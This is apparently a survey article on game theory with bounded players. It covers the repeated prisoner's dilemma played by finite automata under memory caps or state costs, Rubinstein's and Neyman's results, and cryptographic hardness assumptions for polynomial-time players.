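# Games played by machines: bounded memory, costly computation and cryptography in strategic play

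## Repeated games, automata and the ways a player can be limited

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Its standard model assumes that players remember everything that has happened, have a plan for every contingency, and find the best plan without effort. Starting in the 1980s, some economists and computer scientists replaced this ideal player with a machine, which at first had a fixed number of memory states and in later work ran a program in limited time. This matters because many of the theory's conclusions depend on plans that no person or computer could carry out, and some of those conclusions change when players cannot use them.

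### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

The prisoner's dilemma is the example used throughout the field. Two players choose at the same time, without talking, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first. Rubinstein (1998) uses the same numbers in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

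D yields one more than C whatever the other player does, 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. The pair (D, D) is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only his own.

When the same two people play a game repeatedly, each learning after every round what the other did, the one-round game is called the stage game of a repeated game. A strategy is now a much larger object, a rule that specifies an action for every possible history of play. Theorists compare the resulting streams of payoffs by either their long-run average per round or their discounted total. With discounting, a payoff counts δ times as much as the same payoff one round earlier, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and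 1. Theorists then multiply the total by 1−δ so that a steady 3 per round is worth 3. A patient player has a δ close to 1.

Repeating a game lets players threaten to punish defection. Suppose each player follows the grim strategy: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Two grim players get 3 in every round. A player who defects instead gets 4 once and at most 1 in each later round, which is worth at most 4(1−δ) + δ = 4 − 3δ on the discounted scale. That is no better than 3 when δ is at least 1/3, so even rather impatient players have no reason to defect.

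The general result, called the folk theorem, is that if the players are patient, nearly every feasible payoff pair that gives each player more than his minimax value is an equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game. A payoff pair is feasible if it is a weighted average of the pairs in the table's four cells. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the other players, randomizing independently, can hold him when he plays his best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player gets at least 1 by always defecting and can get no more than 1 if his opponent always defects.

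The proof constructs an equilibrium from a cycle of outcomes with the right average payoffs. Both players follow the cycle, and if either departs from it, the other holds him to his minimax value forever. For example, alternating (C, C) with (D, C) gives the players averages of 3.5 and 1.5, and the second player accepts this because refusing would bring him 1. With these payoffs, a player's average in equilibrium can be anything from 1 to 3⅔. The theorem thus accounts for cooperation, but also for almost every other outcome, and Rubinstein introduced complexity partly to reduce this huge set.

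How low an opponent can hold a player's payoff may depend on whether the opponent can randomize. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins show the same side and loses 1 if they differ. An opponent who must settle on a definite side cannot stop that player from winning, but one who tosses the coin holds the player to an average of 0. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, distinguishes these two values, and the gap between them becomes important when one player has enough memory to predict the other's supposedly random choices. Punishments can also differ in whether the threat behind them is empty, meaning that the player who makes it would not want to carry it out if the occasion arose. Grim's threat is not empty in the prisoner's dilemma, since when both players defect forever, neither gains by stopping alone. In other games, a punishment may hurt the punisher as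 well. Rubinstein notes that the folk theorem still holds even if only strategies without empty threats are allowed, though the discounted case requires a weak extra condition on the game.

None of this works if both players know which round is the last. In round 100 of 100, there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can then change what happens in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. A related argument shows that players never cooperate in a Nash equilibrium without randomization. If they did, a player who cooperated in the last round with any cooperation could instead defect in that round and every later one. He would gain 1 at once and lose nothing afterwards, because he was already getting 1 per round and a constant defector never gets less.

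Letting players randomize does not produce cooperation, and neither does a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately advises each player. Neyman contrasts this result with experiments, in which people do achieve some cooperation. Rubinstein suggests a reading of the two models that reduces the contrast a little. On his reading, the infinitely repeated game is the right model whenever the players leave the endpoint out of their reasoning, even if an endpoint exists. This does not explain why they would leave it out, but limited memory is one possible explanation.

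### Strategies as automata

An automaton is the simplest theoretical model of a computer. For a player in a repeated game it consists of four things, written (Q, q⁰, f, τ):

- Q, a finite set of states
- q⁰, the initial state
- f, an action function, which assigns C or D to each state
- τ, a transition function, which picks the next state from the present state and the opponent's last action

In the first round the automaton is in state q⁰ and plays f(q⁰). If the opponent plays a, the automaton moves to state τ(q⁰, a) and plays that state's action in the second round, and so on. The automaton's only memory is its current state, so it behaves identically after any two histories that lead to the same state. Its size is its number of states.

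The strategy of always cooperating needs one state, with action C, and both arrows out of that state return to it. Always defecting is the same, but with action D. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, needs two states, one with action C and one with action D. It starts in the C state. From either state, an opponent's C leads to the C state and an opponent's D leads to the D state. Grim has the same states and the same start, and differs from tit for tat in only one arrow. In the D state, an opponent's C leads back to the D state, so the automaton never leaves it.

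When two automata meet, their play must eventually repeat. Machines with m₁ and m₂ states have only m₁ × m₂ joint positions, and once a joint position recurs, everything that followed it recurs too. In an example from Rubinstein, a four-state machine cooperates (C) until the opponent defects (D), then defects for three rounds whatever happens, then starts again. Its opponent, a two-state machine, starts with C, then plays D whenever the other machine has just cooperated and C whenever it has just defected. Their play runs (C, C), (C, D), (D, D), (D, C), (D, C) and then repeats. Over this five-round cycle, the first machine's average payoff is 2.4 and the second's is 1.6. Because every pair of automata ends in a cycle, the long-run average payoff always exists.

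Anyone can pad an automaton with useless states, so the natural measure of a strategy's complexity is the size of the smallest automaton that plays it. Neyman shows that this size equals the number of different continuations of the strategy, meaning the strategies that remain to be played after the various histories that can arise while the player follows it. Grim has two continuations, grim itself and, after a defection by the opponent, always defecting. A strategy that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects from the 100th onwards has 100, because planning to defect in 40 rounds' time is different from planning to defect in 39. A player who wants to exploit a known last round therefore needs enough states to count the rounds.

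A finite automaton cannot play a strategy that has infinitely many distinct continuations. Chen, Tang and Wang (2017), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, mention a simple example, which is to defect if the other player has so far defected more often than he has cooperated. The difference between the two counts can grow without bound, and each value of it needs its own state.

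### Too many strategies

One reason to limit players is that the standard theory lets them choose from a huge number of strategies. Before round t of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the opponent may have played any of 2^(t−1) sequences of actions, and a strategy must specify a reply to each. Over T rounds that makes 2^T − 1 choices and therefore 2^(2^T − 1) strategies, a number that grows double exponentially. There are 8 strategies for two rounds and 128 for three, and for ten rounds the number of strategies has 308 digits. In Neyman's illustration, writing out the number for the hundred-round game in decimal would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium only if neither player could do better by switching to any of these alternatives. By comparison, automata with at most two states yield just 26 different strategies.

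Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s for a theory of bounded rationality that would account for human limits and cover how people reach decisions as well as which decisions would be best. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) thought Simon's ideas had won more recognition than influence, because economists found decision procedures hard to model formally and had no single natural theory of them. He chose to analyse somewhat artificial models rather than wait for such a theory.

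Robert Aumann had pointed to suitable ones in 1981. He mentioned two ways to represent a limited player of a repeated game: finite automata, and bounded recall, under which a strategy may depend only on the last k rounds. Bounded recall is the tighter restriction. An automaton with 4^k states, one for each possible memory of k rounds, can play any strategy of recall k. The reverse fails, because an automaton can hold on to an old fact while recall loses it. Take a player who recalls only his opponent's last k actions. He cannot play grim, since k rounds of good behaviour wipe out all trace of the defection. (If he also recalls his own actions he can, because his own last D tells him to carry on.)

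### Charging for memory and capping it

Requiring players to use finite automata changes almost nothing if the automata can be any size. Rubinstein's book proves that the folk theorem still holds, because each player needs only K states to support a cycle of K outcomes, plus one more for punishment. To make a real difference, a limit has to apply to the number of states. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) traces two lines of work that impose such a limit.

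Rubinstein began the line of work in which players are penalized for complexity. Each player may choose any automaton but incurs a penalty for every state in it, whether or not play ever reaches that state. The penalty can be a fixed amount per state, or so small that it only breaks ties, in which case the player compares average payoffs first and sizes second. Rubinstein assumed the latter in 1986. Neyman had begun the other line a year earlier, in which a player may use up to m states without penalty. Both lines study machine games, where each player chooses a machine once, before the first round, and the machine then plays every round.

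A timing game in Rubinstein's book can be used to compare a cap on an automaton's states with a charge for each state. The game lasts at most T rounds. In each round both players choose to continue or stop, and the game ends as soon as anyone stops. If both continue, each gets 3 for that round. If both stop, each gets 1; if only one stops, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. Players without either limit stop in the first round, by backward induction. Against an opponent who never stops, a player can do better than always continuing only by stopping in exactly round T. This gains him 2 but requires an automaton with T states. If automata are capped at fewer than T states, he cannot do this, and continuing to the end becomes an equilibrium. If each state instead carries a charge of c, he can do it but gains nothing if the charge for the T − 1 extra states is at least 2, that is, if c is at least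 2/(T − 1). In a game of at most 101 rounds, a charge of 0.02 per state is enough.

Here the charge and the cap both help the players, but their effects differ in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. A cap lets players keep grim's punishment state without penalty, but under a charge that state is wasteful because two grim players never use it. As Muhammad and Joseph (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, either player can switch to the one-state cooperator, get the same payoffs and avoid the charge for the extra state. Rubinstein later proved that lasting mutual cooperation is impossible under a demanding version of the charge, while Neyman proved that a cap can make cooperation possible in games of known length.

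Both lines of work place no limit on a player's ability to choose a machine. Rubinstein concedes that a player who must balance payoff against the machine's size has, in a sense, a harder problem than the ideal player of the standard theory. He does not find this peculiar, because people often calculate at length how to allow for the limits of whoever will carry out their plans, including their own later selves. That defence is easier to accept for a firm that writes rules for its clerks than for a person deciding alone on the spot. He also calls his measure of complexity naive because it counts the machine's states and ignores how intricate the transitions between them are.

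### Turing machines, polynomial time and unbroken codes

An automaton is a poor model of a player who can write a computer program. The general model of a program is the Turing machine, which follows a finite list of instructions but has storage that can grow without limit. It can carry out any procedure that an ordinary computer can, including keeping an unlimited tally of defections, which no finite automaton can do. Megiddo and Wigderson (1986), in *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*, applied Turing machines to the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the same year as Rubinstein's paper on automata.

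Against any automaton, there is a best reply that needs no more states than the automaton has, but against some Turing machines, no Turing machine can play a best reply. Nachbar and Zame (1996) showed this for the discounted prisoner's dilemma in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*.

Theorists therefore usually limit Turing machines as well, most often by time. A polynomial-time player is one whose running time is at most a fixed power of the size of the problem, n. This boundary is crude, but it separates very different running times. With n = 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need a thousandth of a second for n³ steps and about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

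In cryptography, n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key. A polynomial-time player might still guess a key by luck, so cryptographers disregard negligible probabilities, meaning those smaller than one over any polynomial in n once n is large enough. By this definition 1/2ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not, even though it is only 10⁻²⁰ when n = 100. The definition suits polynomial-time players because polynomially many attempts, each with a negligible chance of success, still have only a negligible chance of succeeding overall.

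Theorems about games in which players send coded messages rest on a hardness assumption, that no polynomial-time method can break the code. The proof shows that if a player could gain noticeably by deviating, the deviation could be converted into such a method. Under the assumption, then, no such deviation exists. For example, *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) shows how to find an approximate Nash equilibrium of a repeated game in polynomial time, a problem that earlier work had suggested is intractable. The result applies to players who are themselves polynomial-time machines with memory, and it assumes that public-key encryption exists (a system in which anybody can encode a message but only the holder of a private key can read it).

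Nobody has proved an assumption of this kind. A proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time cannot be solved in polynomial time. Whether P ≠ NP was still an open question in late November 2026. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough to prove the assumption, because the problems behind a particular code might still be easy to solve.

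Plausible hardness assumptions sometimes turn out false. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP on which many results in his field had relied. He lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, then raised it to 96 when the same companies proved an algebraic counterpart. If P equalled NP and there were a practical method for solving NP problems, public-key encryption would fail. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, list bank transactions and nuclear secrets among the things at stake. The theorems about games would still be true as conditionals, but no codes would satisfy their assumptions.

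### Kinds of evidence

Exact proofs show what happens for given payoffs, costs and machine sizes. Muhammad and Joseph, for example, calculate the highest charge per state at which eventual mutual cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium. Other proofs concern limits. Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* establishes what the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches as games grow longer and machines larger, but such a result need not show how long a game must be before the limit approximates its equilibrium payoffs well. A proof that rests on a hardness assumption can show that no polynomial-time player gains more than a negligible amount by deviating, as long as the assumption holds and the keys are long enough. Computer simulations can show which machines do well against a particular population of opponents, or which ones tend to evolve under particular rules, but they cannot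 rule out a better machine that nobody entered. Laboratory experiments can show how often people cooperate and how that changes with the length of the game or the load on their memory, but experimenters have to infer people's strategies from a limited number of choices.

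## Proofs about players who pay for each state of memory

Even a tiny charge for memory undermines the threats on which the folk theorem relies, because players who cooperate for fear of punishment never use their punishment states and can save by dropping them. Rubinstein built his 1986 model of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma around this problem. He had in mind a tiny fee for each state, charged in every period, and modeled it as a charge that only breaks ties between machines with equal average payoffs. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because a dictionary also compares second letters only when the first letters match. A player with these preferences would add a million states to raise his average payoff by a hundredth. Rubinstein saw a strength in this extreme assumption, since an equilibrium then has to withstand deviations by machines of any complexity.

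### Why players drop unused threats

Two grim machines are not an equilibrium of this game, since either player can switch to the one-state cooperator and save a state. Tit for tat fails for the same reason, although its threat is much milder. (Evolutionary models of automata have a similar problem, since an unconditional cooperator does as well as grim in a population of grim players.) After such a switch, the two machines are still not an equilibrium, because the other player can now switch to always defecting, which also takes one state, and average 4. Once both always defect, neither can raise his average or use fewer states.

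Rubinstein compared this to social institutions and human abilities, which often decay, or which people readily discard, when nobody uses them regularly.

The argument assumes that a player who simplifies his own machine takes the other's machine as fixed. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, considers players who also take into account how the opponent would respond. He calls a pair of machines a lean equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in payoffs alone and neither player can simplify his machine without destroying that property. Two grim machines form a lean equilibrium. The only one-state machine that does as well against grim is the constant cooperator, and a player who adopted it would give his opponent a reason to defect. Chen proves that every equilibrium under lexicographic preferences is lean, but the converse is false, because the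 grim pair is lean and is not an equilibrium under those preferences.

The better assumption seems to depend on what opponents can see. If a firm can secretly dismiss the staff who would run a price war, its rivals have nothing to react to, and Rubinstein's argument applies. If the dismissals would be public, the firm should expect a reaction, and Chen's version is more convincing.

### Optimal at every stage of play

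Rubinstein's solution concept, semi-perfect equilibrium, is stricter than Nash equilibrium. It requires that, at every round that play reaches, neither player could do better by replacing his machine while the other's machine carries on from its current state. Doing better means getting a higher average payoff, or the same average with fewer states. A player can thus discard a state as soon as he has no further use for it, so every state of an equilibrium machine must recur forever. Players can still make threats, but they have to carry them out through states that they use anyway.

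Since both machines are finite, play eventually settles into a cycle. Rubinstein proved that in equilibrium neither machine enters the same state twice within a cycle. Suppose player 1's machine did. It would behave the same way after both visits, so player 2 could make it repeat the stretch between them or skip it. He would repeat the stretch if his average payoff over it were higher than over the whole cycle, and skip it if it were lower, so in equilibrium the two averages must be equal. But then he could repeat the shortest such stretch forever and get the same average with fewer states, which equilibrium rules out.

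The other fact is that the players always change their actions at the same time. Consider the three-round cycle (C, C), (D, C), (C, D), which gives each player an average payoff of 7/3. Player 2 cooperates twice and then defects, but he can do this with one C state instead of two. He stays in it while player 1 cooperates and moves to his D state when player 1 defects in the second round. This saves him a state without changing play. Rubinstein describes the player as relying on a "free" service that his opponent provides. Whenever one player changes his action while the other repeats his, the one who repeats can save a state in this way.

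Because the players change actions together, a cycle can contain only (C, C) and (D, D), or only (C, D) and (D, C). These pairs are the two diagonals of the payoff table.

The next step of the proof eliminates every cycle on the first diagonal except permanent defection. If the players cooperate in every round of the cycle, each needs only one state, and that state cannot punish a defection. If they alternate (C, C) with (D, D), each averages 2 with one C state and one D state. Suppose player 1 defects when he should cooperate. Player 2's machine can respond only by moving to its D state, as it would have done anyway, or by staying in its C state, which is even better for player 1. So player 1 can defect in every round and average at least 5/2.

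With a longer cycle, a machine could punish a defection by jumping to a worse part of the cycle. To deter player 1 from defecting in some (C, C) round, the jump must skip a stretch of rounds in which his average payoff would have been higher than his average over the whole cycle. If that stretch ends with (D, D) rounds, dropping them raises its average, so we can assume it ends with (C, C). But player 1 could defect in that round too, so another better-than-average stretch must follow, and so on. Because the cycle has finitely many rounds, these stretches, laid end to end, eventually return to the starting point of an earlier one. By then they cover a whole number of cycles, over which player 1 must get exactly his average, and this is impossible if every stretch is better than average.

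On the other diagonal, the players take turns playing D. Rubinstein's chapter *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (2021, revised August 2026) gives a simple example, a machine with two states, Take and Give. In Take, the machine plays D and moves to Give only after the other player has played C. In Give, it plays C and then moves to Take whatever the other player does. Both players use this machine, but player 1 starts in Take and player 2 in Give. Play alternates between (D, C) and (C, D), and each player's average payoff is 2.

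Neither player can average more than 2, because when his partner is in Take he has to accept a payoff of 0 to move the partner to Give, where he can get at most 4. A player who always defects gets stuck facing Take and averages 1. A player who always cooperates alternates between 0 and 3, for an average of 3/2. Both states are therefore worth keeping. The threat requires no extra state because it consists of remaining in Take, which each player already needs for his own turn.

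The turns need not be equal. If player 1 takes twice for every time he gives, the averages are 8/3 and 4/3. If he takes three times for every time he gives, player 2 averages only 1, which he could get from the one-state machine that always defects, so the arrangement breaks down. Rubinstein proved that the only possibilities are permanent defection and cycles of this kind in which each player averages more than 1. Even the best of these cycles gives the two players a total of only 4 per round, compared with the 6 that unlimited players could get from mutual cooperation.

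### Choosing a machine once and for all

Cooperation returns if players cannot change machines during play. In Rubinstein's second example, each machine has a Showoff state and a Cooperative state, and starts in Showoff. In Showoff it plays D, and moves to Cooperative only if the other player also plays D. In Cooperative it plays C, and returns to Showoff only if the other player plays D. Two such machines defect in the first round and cooperate in every later one, so each player's long-run average payoff is 3.

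Against a player who always defects, this machine alternates between D and C, so he gets 1 and 4 by turns and averages 5/2. A player who always cooperates never gets it out of Showoff and averages 0. So no one-state machine is good enough. A larger machine would not help either, because a player can cooperate with this one forever for 3, leave it in Showoff for 0, or move it back and forth for 5/2, and no mixture of these averages more than 3.

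The threat of punishment survives because each player needs Showoff in the opening round, whereas two grim players have no use for their punishment state. This pair is a Nash equilibrium but not a semi-perfect one, because after the first round both players would like to discard Showoff. With discounting, the pair is an equilibrium if δ is above 1/2. A player who defects once gets 4 now and 1 in the next round instead of 3 in both, and 4 + δ is less than 3 + 3δ exactly when δ exceeds 1/2. Grim needs a δ of only 1/3, but its punishment lasts forever, while this one lasts a single round.

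Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) worked out the theory of such equilibria in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. They required only Nash equilibrium, and their structural results hold for many ways of trading payoff against complexity. They first prove, in four steps, that the two machines must have the same number of states.

1. Let player 1's machine have n states. What it will do from now on depends only on its current state and on player 2's future actions. Player 2 therefore has a best action for each of the n states, and it is the same every time that state recurs.
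2. Player 2 can carry out this plan with n states. He gives his machine one state for each state of player 1's machine, and assigns to it the best action against that state. After each round, his machine moves to the copy of whichever state player 1's machine is entering. The two machines start together and stay in step.
3. No other strategy, however complex, does better against player 1's machine. If player 2 had more than n states, he could switch to this machine, get at least the same payoff and save states. In equilibrium he therefore has at most n.
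4. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that player 1 has no more states than player 2, so the numbers are equal.

Each machine is therefore also a best reply for a player who ignores complexity. A player getting less than the maximum could switch to the copying machine, which gets the maximum with no more states. So every equilibrium of the machine game is also an equilibrium of the ordinary repeated game, and the penalty for memory only removes equilibria.

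How many it removes depends on a refinement of step 2. Suppose player 2 plays the same action in two rounds in which player 1 plays different actions. Player 1's machine must be in different states in those rounds, so the copying machine has a separate state for each. Player 2 can merge these two states, because he plays the same action in both and can work out from player 1's action which state to enter next. He then gets the same payoff with n − 1 states, which contradicts the result that both machines have n. In equilibrium, then, each action of one player always goes with the same action of the other, from the first round onwards.

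The players can again use only one diagonal of the table. An equilibrium path may begin with an introductory phase, whose states the machines use only once, and then it enters a cycle. In both phases, the state of one machine determines the state of the other.

With lexicographic preferences and long-run averages, the possible payoffs form a cross. One arm runs from (1, 1) to (3, 3), the payoffs from mixing (D, D) with (C, C) in different proportions. The other lies between (1, 3) and (3, 1), the payoffs from taking turns defecting, and the arms meet at (2, 2). The folk theorem allows a quadrilateral of payoffs with corners at (1, 1), (1, 3⅔), (3, 3) and (3⅔, 1). Alternating (C, C) with (D, C) gives averages of 3.5 and 1.5, which are inside the quadrilateral but not on the cross. The cycle (C, C), (D, C), (C, D) gives each player 7/3, which is on the cross, but the players have to get it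 another way, by both cooperating in two rounds out of three and both defecting in the third.

Rubinstein and Abreu call the change a "striking discontinuity" because it happens as soon as memory has any cost. The cross still contains both full cooperation and permanent defection, so the theorem does not predict which the players will reach. It mainly rules out most unequal divisions and requires players who cooperate to display their threats first.

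### Charging for more, and hiding less

The result does not require an infinitely small fee. If the fee is c per state, subtracted from the player's average payoff, both two-state examples still hold as long as c is at most 1/2, because the best one-state alternative lowers the average by 1/2 and saves c. More generally, Hernández and Solan (2014) point out in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* that if players cannot randomize, any sufficiently small positive fee confines them to the same kind of coordinated play.

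What the players pay for matters much more. A small change to the original model is enough to eliminate cooperation. In *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, Banks and Sundaram (1990) assumed that a player cares first about his payoff, then about having fewer states, and then about having fewer transitions, the arrows that lead from one state to the next. If two arrows leave a state, the player has to watch what his opponent does, so the extra charge is in effect a cost of monitoring. Later theorists have charged Turing machines for running time, and experimenters have measured how much people dislike extra states.

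Under this ranking, the argument against unused punishment states also applies to unused arrows. In the give-and-take pair, the arrow that keeps a machine in Take after the opponent defects is never used. A player can delete it and let his machine move on to Give whatever the opponent does. But the opponent can then defect in every round against a machine that simply alternates D and C, and average 5/2 instead of 2. Showoff has a similar unused arrow, which holds a player there if his opponent cooperates. Banks and Sundaram proved that in equilibrium each machine has exactly as many arrows as states, so its moves don't depend on what the opponent does. Each player's action must then be a best reply to the other's in every round, and in the prisoner's dilemma both always defect.

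Giving players duplicate actions, meaning actions with different names and the same payoffs, enlarges the set of equilibria again. In *Finite automata equilibria with discounting*, Piccione (1992) showed that, with discounting and minimal complexity costs, this duplication restores the folk theorem in full. For example, the cycle (C, C), (D, C) is impossible in equilibrium because player 2 repeats C while player 1 changes actions. If player 2 has a second way to cooperate, C′, with the same payoffs as C, then the cycle (C, C), (D, C′) gives the same payoffs as the first cycle and meets the requirement that the players change actions together.

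This makes it hard to apply the cross to real conflicts. People can usually cooperate in more than one way, and two people who can deliver the same goods by road or by rail have duplicate actions in Piccione's sense. The cross is specific to the two-by-two table, so an economist who describes the same situation with a larger table may get a different answer.

The order of moves matters too. In Piccione and Rubinstein's *Finite automata play a repeated extensive game* (1993), players move one after another in each round and see only the moves that occur. In one such game, player 1 either stops, for payoffs of 2 and 0, or trusts player 2. If trusted, player 2 either shares, for payoffs of 3 and 1, or keeps, for payoffs of 1 and 3. Patient players without memory costs can sustain trust and sharing, because player 1 can threaten to stop.

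Players who are charged for each state cannot sustain sharing in equilibrium. If player 2 ever shared in equilibrium, he would share every time he moved, so he would need only one state. Since the two machines have equal sizes, player 1 would also have one state and would always trust. Player 2 would then do better to keep. In the only equilibrium, player 1 stops in every round because player 2 would otherwise keep.

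If the two players chose simultaneously and saw each other's choices, they could mix rounds of trust and sharing with rounds in which player 1 stops and player 2 chooses to keep, which would let player 1 see player 2's threat. When moves are sequential, player 2 doesn't get to move after player 1 stops. Nobody sees what he would have done, so he can forget his plan without anyone noticing. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that whenever the stage game is sequential and all moves are visible, equilibrium play repeats a single Nash equilibrium of the stage game forever.

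### Randomizing over machines

Rubinstein and Abreu's players choose a definite machine and would accept any amount of memory for the smallest gain. Hernández and Solan changed both assumptions. Their players pay c for each state and may choose their automata at random, and the theorem describes what happens as c approaches zero. With two players, every feasible payoff pair that gives each more than his minimax value becomes possible again, apart from a technical condition on the game. (They use the minimax value for opponents who do not randomize, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma in any case.)

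In their worked example, the players repeat a six-round cycle with one (D, D), two (C, C) and three (C, D). The average payoffs are 7/6 and 19/6, far from the cross. Player 1 cooperates in five of the six rounds, but player 2 cooperates in only two of those five, so no pair of definite machines could sustain the cycle.

Play has three phases, whose lengths depend on a number k.

- In the punishment phase, the players both defect for k³ rounds.
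- In the babbling phase, they alternate k rounds of (C, C) with k rounds of (D, D), k times over, and finish with k + 1 rounds of (C, C).
- In the regular phase, they repeat the six-round cycle forever.

Hernández and Solan compare this to a meeting between two strangers who exchange threats, then make small talk, and finally get down to business. The threats have the same function as the Showoff round. In the regular phase, each machine reuses some states from the babbling phase, and a few of these must accept either C or D from the opponent. The small talk hides which states these are, because an opponent who knew could choose the action with the higher payoff there without triggering punishment.

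Each player therefore picks at random among k/4 automata of the same size that differ in where the reused states are. If the opponent departs from the agreed play, at most one of these automata fails to detect it, and the others return to the start and punish him for k³ rounds. Under lexicographic preferences, he would use a much larger machine to search for the reused states, because any gain in average payoff would outweigh the extra states. A charge of c per state prevents this if it is high enough to make the search unprofitable and low enough that the players' own machines are still worth having. As c falls, the machines grow, but slowly enough that their total cost approaches zero.

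This proof needs both the charge for memory and randomization. A charge without randomization leaves the cross unchanged. Hernández and Solan show with a three-action game that randomization with lexicographic preferences adds some payoffs, but they did not know the full set.

The theorem shows what is possible and does not describe how anyone plays. In the six-round example, k must be at least 40, and at k = 40 the two machines have 67,241 and 67,244 states. Rubinstein and Abreu had also objected that randomizing is itself a complex operation, which players with limited abilities might prefer to avoid. Hernández and Solan reply that the person who chooses the machine may be more capable than the one who carries it out. Their example is an employer who trains salespeople. Training is costly, so each employee follows limited instructions. A buyer who meets salespeople from many firms cannot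 tell which instructions each one follows, so the opponent's machine is random to him even if no one randomized when choosing it.

That reply is reasonable for large populations, but less so for two parties who have dealt with each other for years. The proof also does not extend to three or more players. The best punishment may differ from one opponent to another, and it is not clear how a machine could use all those punishment states during normal play.

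### Simpler bargains and simpler beliefs

Kalyan Chatterjee and Hamid Sabourian studied bargaining among n players who must all agree on how to divide a sum of money. With three or more patient players, standard theory allows any division, possibly after a long delay, even when empty threats are ruled out. A lexicographic preference for simpler strategies still allows any division, but agreement must come within n periods. If players also make occasional mistakes, only one division remains. When two patient players bargain over a long-term agreement while continuing to play a stage game, even a slight preference for simplicity can rule out every inefficient outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same preference can rule out the best outcome.

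*Nash equilibrium when players account for the complexity of their forecasts* (Eliaz, 2003) assumes that players want simple beliefs about their opponents, whereas the players above want simple strategies for themselves. Eliaz gives the example of an intelligence officer who prefers a simple report on the enemy because many people will relay it to the chief of staff and could garble it. A forecast is simpler if it involves fewer changes of state or fewer reactions to what the other side does. A pair of machines is stable if they are best replies to each other and neither player could justify a best reply with a forecast simpler than the opponent's actual machine.

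In the prisoner's dilemma, only two paths survive, cooperation in every round and defection in every round. Grim passes this test, although it failed Rubinstein's. To justify cooperating, a player has to believe that his opponent would react to a defection, and no forecast simpler than grim includes a reaction. In chicken, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, so an officer facing a grim opponent can falsely report that the enemy always defects and still lead the chief of staff to cooperate, which is the right choice. Steady cooperation therefore fails in chicken, and play in each round has to be a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

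In a related model by Ran Spiegler, as Eliaz describes it, players must justify their choices afterwards. Each must offer the simplest hypothesis about his opponent's strategy that is consistent with what the opponent has done. A threat that the opponent never had to carry out is not part of that behavior, so if a player cites the threat as his reason for cooperating, a simpler hypothesis may fit just as well.

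## Proofs about players whose memory is capped in a game of known length

Grim and tit for tat keep their threats when memory is capped, but not when players are charged for it. A capped player may be unable to tell when the game is about to end, and backward induction depends on knowing this. Neyman introduced the idea in a three-page note, *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985).

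### Counting to a hundred

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds, and each must choose an automaton with at most 99 states. If both choose tit for tat, they cooperate throughout and get 300 each. A player who cooperated for 99 rounds and defected only in the last would get 297 + 4 = 301.

To do this, his automaton needs 100 states, one for each round, because the other machine always plays C, so its moves don't help with counting the rounds.

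Defecting before the last round lowers a player's total. Suppose a player facing tit for tat defects k times in a row and then cooperates again. He gets 4 for the first defection, 1 for each of the others, and 0 in the round when he returns to C. His total over those k + 1 rounds is k + 3, which is 2k less than the 3k + 3 he would have got by cooperating. If he defects until the game ends, he avoids the final 0 and gets k + 3 instead of 3k, which is a gain only if k is 1. Adding even one earlier defection to a defection in round 100 reduces the total to 299. A player can get more than 300 only by defecting in round 100 and at no other time, which no permitted machine can do. So two tit-for-tat machines are an equilibrium for any cap from 2 to 99 states. Golbeck (2005), in *Finite Automata to Represent Bounded Rationality*, credits Neyman with the general version, for N rounds and at most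 N − 1 states.

Cooperation can survive even if only one player's memory is capped. Let player 1 have at most 98 states and use tit for tat, while player 2 may use any machine. Player 2's best reply is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which he can do with a 100-state machine that also defects forever if player 1 defects first. Player 1 then gets 297 and player 2 gets 301. Player 1 would get 299 by defecting first in round 99, but that takes 99 states. With 98 states, he can defect first in round 98 at the latest, which gives him 291 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 297, the same as he gets from tit for tat.

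The equilibrium with both players capped at 99 states depends on machines that do not toss coins during play. Suppose one player instead uses a machine with 98 cooperative states in a row, each with a 2 per cent chance of repeating for another round, followed by a state in which it defects forever. Against tit for tat, it first defects in round 100 with probability 0.27, for a total of 301, and in round 99 with probability 0.14, for a total of 299. Otherwise it gets 300. On average it does slightly better than tit for tat, so the equilibrium fails.

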